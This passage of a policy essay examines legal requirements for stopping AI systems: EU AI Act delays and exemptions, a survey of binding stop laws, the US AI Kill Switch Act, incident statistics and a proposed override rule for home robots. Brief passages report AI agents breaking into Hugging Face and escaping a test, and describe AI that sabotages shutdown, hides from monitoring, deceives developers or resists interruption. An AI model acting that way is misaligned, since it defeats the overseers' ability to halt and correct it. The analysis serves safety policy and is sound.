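The exemption in the table's last column matters more than the delay. According to the amending law's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date can keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer that sells its first AI-controlled pump in July 2028 could still be selling identical pumps in 2038 without meeting Article 14, although medical-device law would still apply. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline, August 2, 2030.

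Product rules usually exempt products people already own, as the *Refrigerator Safety Act* did. But that act required every new refrigerator shipped from 1958 to have an inside release, even if the model was older. The AI Act's exemption also covers units of existing models that have not been made yet. China's car-door standard lets existing models stay on sale too, but only until January 1, 2029.

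The Act's exemption has no end date for private buyers, though the arguments for it support only a few years' grace. A maker who changes an approved product has to pay to test it again and may need a new approval, and a hurried change can introduce new faults.

Companies with a product nearly ready now have a reason to launch it before the deadline and then avoid significant changes. Avoiding changes is hard for software makers, most of whom update their products constantly, so a lot depends on what counts as significant, and the preamble gives no measure. A maker will naturally describe each update as minor, but twenty minor updates can produce a very different product. The rule may also discourage companies from adding a stop control to an older model, since the addition might itself count as a significant change and subject the model to every other duty. Regulators could remove that risk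 by announcing that a safety improvement alone won't end the exemption.

### Machines under their own law

Factory robots and other AI-driven machines no longer fall directly under the Act's high-risk rules, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which has its own requirements for stopping machines, will govern them instead. Cars and aircraft were already in a similar position. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the Act, including Article 14, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

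Manufacturers fairly complained that one robot would have had to satisfy two laws with overlapping demands. But Article 14 no longer applies to machines directly, so if the Commission finishes late, the AI requirements for machines will be late too. The provisions that the Commission must carry over cover the system's design, the maker's quality controls and records, and the monitoring and reporting of incidents. They leave out Article 26, which requires users to appoint a trained overseer and to suspend a risky system, so a factory's duty to do those things would have to come from workplace law.

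### Whether the delay was justified

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following one brings a presumption of conformity, as with the emergency-stop standard, so a standard for Article 14 would probably settle what a stop has to do and how to test it. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay largely on the late arrival of these standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They concluded that keeping the original date of August 2026 risked an unjustified rise in costs.

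The standards were still a problem when the amendments took effect. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them a major difficulty and adds that the Commission must now request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. That should save companies work eventually, but it gives the standards bodies a larger task when they are already behind. The Commission also has until August 1, 2027, to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product law. In the meantime, companies can consult a guideline on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA. The new start dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them unless legislators pass another postponement.

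The case for waiting is strongest for small firms. A company that guesses what "effectively" means may pay for a design that fails the eventual standard, while a large competitor can afford to rebuild. Some companies might hold products back from Europe.

The delay was less necessary for the stop control than for most of the Act. Engineers have had an international standard for emergency stops since at least 1996, while deciding whether training data is "sufficiently representative" is a much newer problem. Legislators could have postponed the rules on data and documentation and let the override clauses start on time, at least for systems that are easy to stop safely, such as a hiring tool that staff can ignore. A walking robot is harder to stop safely, so its maker could reasonably want a standard before the rule applies.

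Delay also weakens the incentive to finish the standards. Industry engineers help write them, and their employers gain time whenever the work runs late. This matters even if nobody stalled deliberately. The American generator industry acted on shutoffs when a stricter rule was close, and postponing a deadline reduces the pressure on everyone.

### How rare a binding stop is

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

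- the EU's AI Act;
- two Korean framework acts;
- Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*;
- two Chinese measures, one on generative AI and one on AI that imitates human companionship;
- California's *AI Transparency Act*.

Only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law target a system while it is running. The others target a service or permission to use it. The Chinese measures let regulators order a provider to suspend its service, mainly to control content. California's law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Revoking the licence withdraws permission to use the system, but this requirement has little to do with safety.

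The figure of seven in forty slightly overstates the gap. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one would give seven in 28. Perez also left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that cover older activities now involving AI. Texas, for example, requires its regulator to suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of a driverless car that isn't in safe condition. Some of the strongest powers to stop physical devices may be in such laws, whose titles don't mention AI.

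Since 2020, Korea's older act, the *Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization*, has let the head of any central government agency order a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. The recipient must obey unless it has good cause not to. But the act doesn't require companies to build the shutdown function. The science minister can only recommend that they do, so an agency might order someone to activate a control that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread over the whole government, with no office in charge of it, would work in an emergency.

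Korea's AI act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to arrange human oversight. After an investigation, the minister can order a company to end a violation. The act mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a clause about funding research into it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is more complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension or recall. The law is also stricter than Europe's on older systems. Systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and during that time the authorities can suspend any that risk serious harm. However, the duty to fix, suspend or recall applies only after a serious incident, so the law doesn't clearly require a control that would let a bystander prevent one.

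All these laws also treat stopping as a single act. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Work can continue at one place after a halt at another, but no law in the survey provides for stopping several together. None of the laws covers the power supply, the only one of the six places that the owner of a home robot can easily reach.

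### The United States

No federal statute gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. In June 2026, Perez recounts, the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the last of them returned on July 1. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. There were no written rules for what evidence the order needed or how the company could get it lifted.

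State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Neither law lets the state interrupt the model afterwards. The thirteen chatbot laws require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and three states forbid a chatbot from discouraging a user who wants a break, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. A California bill would have paused a chatbot after a second sign of crisis within 72 hours until a human had reviewed the exchange, but it didn't become law. Perez's list includes no state law on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as power grids, so the survey could have missed a shutdown duty there.

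California came closest to a general stop requirement with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on September 29, 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and every copy or variant under their control. They would have had to state in advance when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

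The current federal proposal is H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has these main terms:

- **Companies covered:** The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
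- **Required capabilities:** The company must be able to stop the model producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.
- **Trigger for an order:** The Secretary of Homeland Security may order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples are an AI that sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring, pursues a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
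- **After an order:** The company must preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then checks.
- **Appeal:** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it.
- **Penalties:** Fines run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

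Those fines are far larger than the daily penalty that Meta faced over its feed. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, which is less than even the lower fine. The bill also covers evidence and appeals, which the June episode lacked. Unlike the EU's Act, it lets an authority order a halt to a running system.

The coverage of Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill is uneven. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, but the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside "structured testing". OpenAI might therefore have fallen outside the bill on both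 counts, although agents that had escaped onto the open internet were arguably no longer in a test.

The bill gives no control to the person using a device. If an AI-driven robot pinned someone to the floor, the law would require the model's developer to have a shutdown capability and to report a covered incident within 15 days. It wouldn't require a button on the robot, and the robot's maker would probably be too small for the bill to cover. An order to shut down a model that thousands of household devices rely on could also leave doors locked or robots standing still with something in their hands. The bill directs the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention household products.

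Supporters can fairly answer that the bill addresses a different danger. A user can unplug a robot, but only the developer can halt a faulty model that is serving millions of people, and it may hesitate to lose the revenue unless someone can order it to act. The high thresholds also spare small companies and universities, so the bill would do little to discourage newcomers. Opponents can reply that the Secretary could make a serious mistake with a power this broad, since "a goal nobody intended" might describe an ordinary software bug, and that an order would take effect before the developer could contest it.

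At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and he will have more influence in January as chair of the House Democratic caucus. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states, as introduced, from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law would, but she had not yet published the text.

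## Writing an override rule for an AI-mediated device

Neither the AI Act nor the American bill reliably gives the person standing beside a household device a way to stop it. A regulator who wanted to do so could start from the older rules for refrigerators, car trunks and mowers. Those rules worked, as far as they did, because five things were more or less true of the products:

1. The person present can see the hazard.
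2. A simple mechanism, independent of the rest of the product, can deal with it.
3. Stopping is safe.
4. One company controls the product.
5. The control stays as sold.

If all five premises hold for an AI-mediated device, a regulator can use the old method of setting a required result, testing a few units and leaving the design to the maker. If a premise fails, the rule needs an extra requirement or a different kind of override.

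| Premise | Smart lock | Home robot | AI-driven drug pump | Driverless tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is visible | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails | Often fails, because nobody is there |
| Simple independent mechanism | Holds | Holds for cutting power, not for a gentle stop | Holds | Holds |
| Stopping is safe | Holds for people inside | Fails if the robot is standing | Depends on the drug | Mostly holds |
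| One company in control | Often fails, but the thumb turn still works | Often fails | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Control stays as sold | Holds for the thumb turn | Fails | Holds for a clamp on the tube | Holds for a fuel cut-off, not for a remote stop |

### Testing the premises

A stop control works well when the danger is obvious. In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, began working on three robots without realising that only two were off. Fortune (2023), citing The Information, reports that the third pinned the engineer against a surface and drew blood, and the engineer got free after another worker hit an emergency stop. A home robot grabbing someone would be just as obvious, but nobody else may be there to help, so the person has to be able to reach the control while being held.

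A wrong dose from a drug pump looks much like a right one. Gaube and colleagues note that intervening requires both recognizing that something is wrong and having the control to act on it. A stop button gives a nurse only the control, so the pump would also have to show what the doctor prescribed and how far the software has moved from it. On a farm, the person most at risk may be a child at the edge of a field who doesn't see the tractor coming, so protection has to come mainly from automatic detection.

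Most of these devices could have a simple override mechanism. A lock can have a metal thumb turn, a nurse can clamp a tube by hand, and a switch on a tractor can cut the fuel and apply the brake. A robot maker can fit a switch that cuts the power, though not all have. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that humanoid robots lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability".

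Making the stop safe is harder, because a standing robot falls when it loses power. According to MIT Technology Review, a study group at the engineering body IEEE named this instability as the main safety problem with humanoids. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. At least one robot can therefore already get down before losing power, but kneeling still depends on the balance software.

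*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that companies using autonomous robots should define approved exit states in advance for when someone withdraws a robot's permission to act. A drug pump needs the same planning. A patient can do without a painkiller for ten minutes, but stopping a drug that is holding up the patient's blood pressure can be fatal within minutes. The safe state for a pump delivering that drug is a fixed rate that a doctor has approved, so the override should switch off the AI and leave the pump running. Many automated insulin pumps already return to a preset rate when they lose their glucose readings. A tractor is simpler because it can usually stop where it is, unless it is crossing a road.

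Many AI products aren't controlled by a single company, because one firm may build the body, another supply the model and a third run the servers. Perez points out that the AI Act can make this worse. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the maker's legal duties. The firm that trained the model, and may still be running it, then owes the new provider information and technical access for certification, but the Act doesn't mention help with stopping the system. Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for a legal duty to help. When the Conficker worm spread from 2008, security firms and internet registries formed a group to contain it, and a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

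For a home device, the simplest solution is to put the whole duty on the company that sells it under its own brand. That company can fit a stop control that halts the device's movement without anyone else's help. The control won't undo what the AI has already done elsewhere, such as sending a message or paying for an order, but those mistakes don't cause physical injuries such as a crushed hand.

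The last premise fails wherever software decides what a control does. An update may change what the button on a robot's chest does without changing the button itself. A new AI model can also change how the robot moves, so tests of the old version may not apply. AI systems may act to prevent their own interruption, which is another reason for a separate controller.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the AI

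Copying the old mandates makes sense only if the problem is that people lack a control. The best evidence on this is Perez's study of AI incidents, in which nothing stopped the system in 972 of 1,213 incidents (about 80%). Perez excluded another 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, and did not count a company as stopping the system if it withdrew its product after the harm was complete.

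Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a cutoff built into the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 that ran on. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop existed, though one was possible, and he recorded what was missing.

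| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

The gap was legal in 506 of the 632 cases, but it was technical in four out of five cases of physical harm and in 30 out of 35 cases involving AI agents. A law that only gave officials the power to order a stop would therefore do little for someone caught by a robot, because the maker must first build a way to stop it.

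The physical figures are less relevant to household devices than they look. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while 15 involved vehicles and only nine involved robots. A technical gap also isn't always a missing control that a person could have used. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. Perez classed the gap as technical because the robot couldn't detect the hazard in time. A button would probably not have helped, because the collision was over before anyone could have pressed it.

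Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classified the incidents separately, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand. The models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, respectively, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

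The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain still. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and he counted fake images and similar material on platforms as legal gaps by convention. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably screen such material would count many of those cases as technical gaps. He had not planned the breakdown by type of harm, and he resolved disagreements about physical harm himself. Still, a gap of 51 to 13 would remain even with a fair number of mistakes.

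### An illustrative rule

Existing standards leave much of the home uncovered. ISO's main safety standard for industrial robots excludes consumer products and robots that serve the public (ISO, 2025). A separate ISO draft for self-balancing robots, still under committee review in mid-2026, also covers only industrial settings. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. China is drafting an ethics standard for humanoids that would require a one-click switch for their emotional functions (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*), but that switch wouldn't stop a robot's physical movements.

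A lawsuit against the American robot maker Figure AI alleges the kind of commercial pressure that an override rule would have to withstand. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that the company's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, accuses it of dismissing his safety proposals to reach the market quickly. According to the law firm DDG, Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and alleges that the company removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance. KMJournal reports that Figure AI calls the allegations false and says it fired him for poor performance.

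The table illustrates what a rule for two household devices might require. A regulator would need to test the numbers on real products.

| Requirement | Smart lock (release from inside) | Home robot (stop control) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Works with no network, no account, crashed software and no batteries | Acts through a separate controller with its own battery, whatever the state of the network, the account and the main AI software |
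| Location and marking | On the door beside the bolt; people can find it by touch in the dark | On the back and both forearms, in red, with a raised edge; someone lying on the floor or held by the wrist can reach one |
| Time to safe state | One movement of at most 25 newtons frees the door within a second | Arms stop pushing within half a second; the robot is down and its motors are off within three seconds; a person can then move its limbs and open its hands with 25 newtons |
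| Updates | No update can block, delay or charge for the release | The same, and the maker repeats the timing test after any update that affects movement or stopping |
| Logging | None | Time of each press, software version and seconds taken to stop; no sound or pictures; the owner can read it without an account |
| Misuse | Nobody can reach the release from outside, for example through a letterbox | Anyone can stop the robot; only someone beside it can restart it |

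A force of 25 newtons is about 5.6 pounds, well under the 15 that the refrigerator standard allows.

The robot's hands must not drop a pan of hot oil, but they must let go of a wrist. If a child can prise the fingers open with 25 newtons, a three-kilogram pot, which weighs about 29 newtons, could force them open too. The rule gives priority to the trapped person, so the maker would have to get the robot to put the pot down first or hold it so that its weight stays off the fingers. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, reports that the 2025 industrial standard calls for an ordinary stop that doesn't accidentally release the load. This stop is also meant to keep workers from using the emergency stop for routine pauses. A home robot could likewise pause when someone says "stop", but a spoken command depends on the AI, so it wouldn't count as the required control.

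The ban on blocking, delaying and charging has to be explicit to prevent companies from complying in name only. Perez describes how Apple responded when a court ordered it to let app makers link to purchases outside their apps. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen. The judge found that Apple had designed the screen to put people off and held the company in contempt, a finding that an appeals court upheld. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention the company's conduct.

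The robot's separate controller should keep the log, because cutting the power can corrupt records on the main computer. The lock has no log because a record of every time someone opened the door from inside would let a controlling partner see when the other person left.

An American version would need different wording for the control's location. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can't dictate design, so it would have to require that people who have never seen the device can find and work the control.

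### Testing with 59 strangers

That requirement needs a number. An inspector could test it as suggested for car doors, by giving adults who have never used the device one attempt each, without instructions. In the lock test, each person would stand in a dim hallway with the power off and have 30 seconds to open the door. In the robot test, the robot would close one hand on a padded cuff around the person's wrist.

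Suppose exactly 95% of such users could manage it. The chance that one person succeeds is 0.95, the chance that two in a row do is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row do is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. If fewer than 95% could manage it, the chance would be smaller. So if all 59 succeed, the inspector can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such users could manage it. With 58 people the chance is 0.051, just above the 5% limit.

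If one of 59 people fails, the inspector can be 95% confident only that at least about 92% of users would succeed. A control that only 95% of people can use would produce no more than one failure in a test of that size about 20% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 93 people to give the original assurance. The chance of no failures is then 0.95^93, about 0.008, and the chance of exactly one is 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, about 0.042, for a total just under 0.05.

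| Failures allowed | People needed | Chance that a control 99% of people can use will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The last column matters to makers because a test with 59 people would fail a very good control almost half the time. A maker should be able to pay for a larger test, but only if it chooses the size beforehand. If an inspector saw one failure among 59 people and then added 34 more to reach 93, a control that only 95% of people can use would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. If a maker could repeat the 59-person test without reporting failures, that control would have an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The regulator should therefore run the test itself or require the maker to report every attempt.

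The calculation applies only to people like those tested. A test of 59 students is weak evidence about people in their eighties, who would need their own group of 59. A 95% standard also allows as many as one person in 20 to stay trapped. Showing that 99% would succeed requires testing 299 people without a failure, which may be worth the cost for a lock that sells in the millions. At $200 a person, the smaller test would cost only $11,800 in payments.

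### Objections

**An override can add error.** People will sometimes stop a machine that was working correctly, and the evidence on human reviewers shows how often they misjudge a computer's advice. Stopping a robot unnecessarily only leaves it kneeling on the kitchen floor, but stopping a drug pump unnecessarily could kill, so the pump's override should return it to a prescribed rate and call a nurse. Gaube and colleagues include the risks that human intervention introduces when they assess whether oversight works. By that measure, a regulator should withdraw a required control if the records show that it injures more people than it saves.

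A manual override can create a security hole. A burglar can break a pane of glass beside the door and reach the thumb turn. The better fix is stronger glass or a shielded handle, because removing the thumb turn could trap the household in a fire. A physical stop on a robot adds little risk, because an intruder close enough to press it could do worse things. A remote stop is more dangerous because one stolen credential might halt every robot of a brand, so the illustrative rule doesn't require one. A maker that adds one should authenticate each command and allow it to stop the robot but not restart it.

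**An override can shift blame to the user.** After an accident, the maker's lawyers can point out that the override button was within reach and nobody pressed it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene, but its software gave that person almost no warning. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

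The law can encourage companies to say that a person was in charge. According to Wilson and colleagues, a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies the same incentive as Article 22.

The rule should still require the control, because without it the victim would have no way to get free, but it should limit how the maker can use the control as a defence. The maker should have to show that the person saw the danger, had time to act and could reach the stop. The user test would help a court decide whether an ordinary person could have worked the control, and the log would show whether the robot responded when someone pressed it. The maker should also have to make the robot as safe as it reasonably can without the button, because some people, such as a sleeping child, can't press it.

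In the United States, this would take more than a safety rule. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a rule doesn't relieve a company of liability, but most states reduce an injured person's damages for their own carelessness. A state legislature could provide that failing to press an emergency stop doesn't count as carelessness unless the maker proves those three things.
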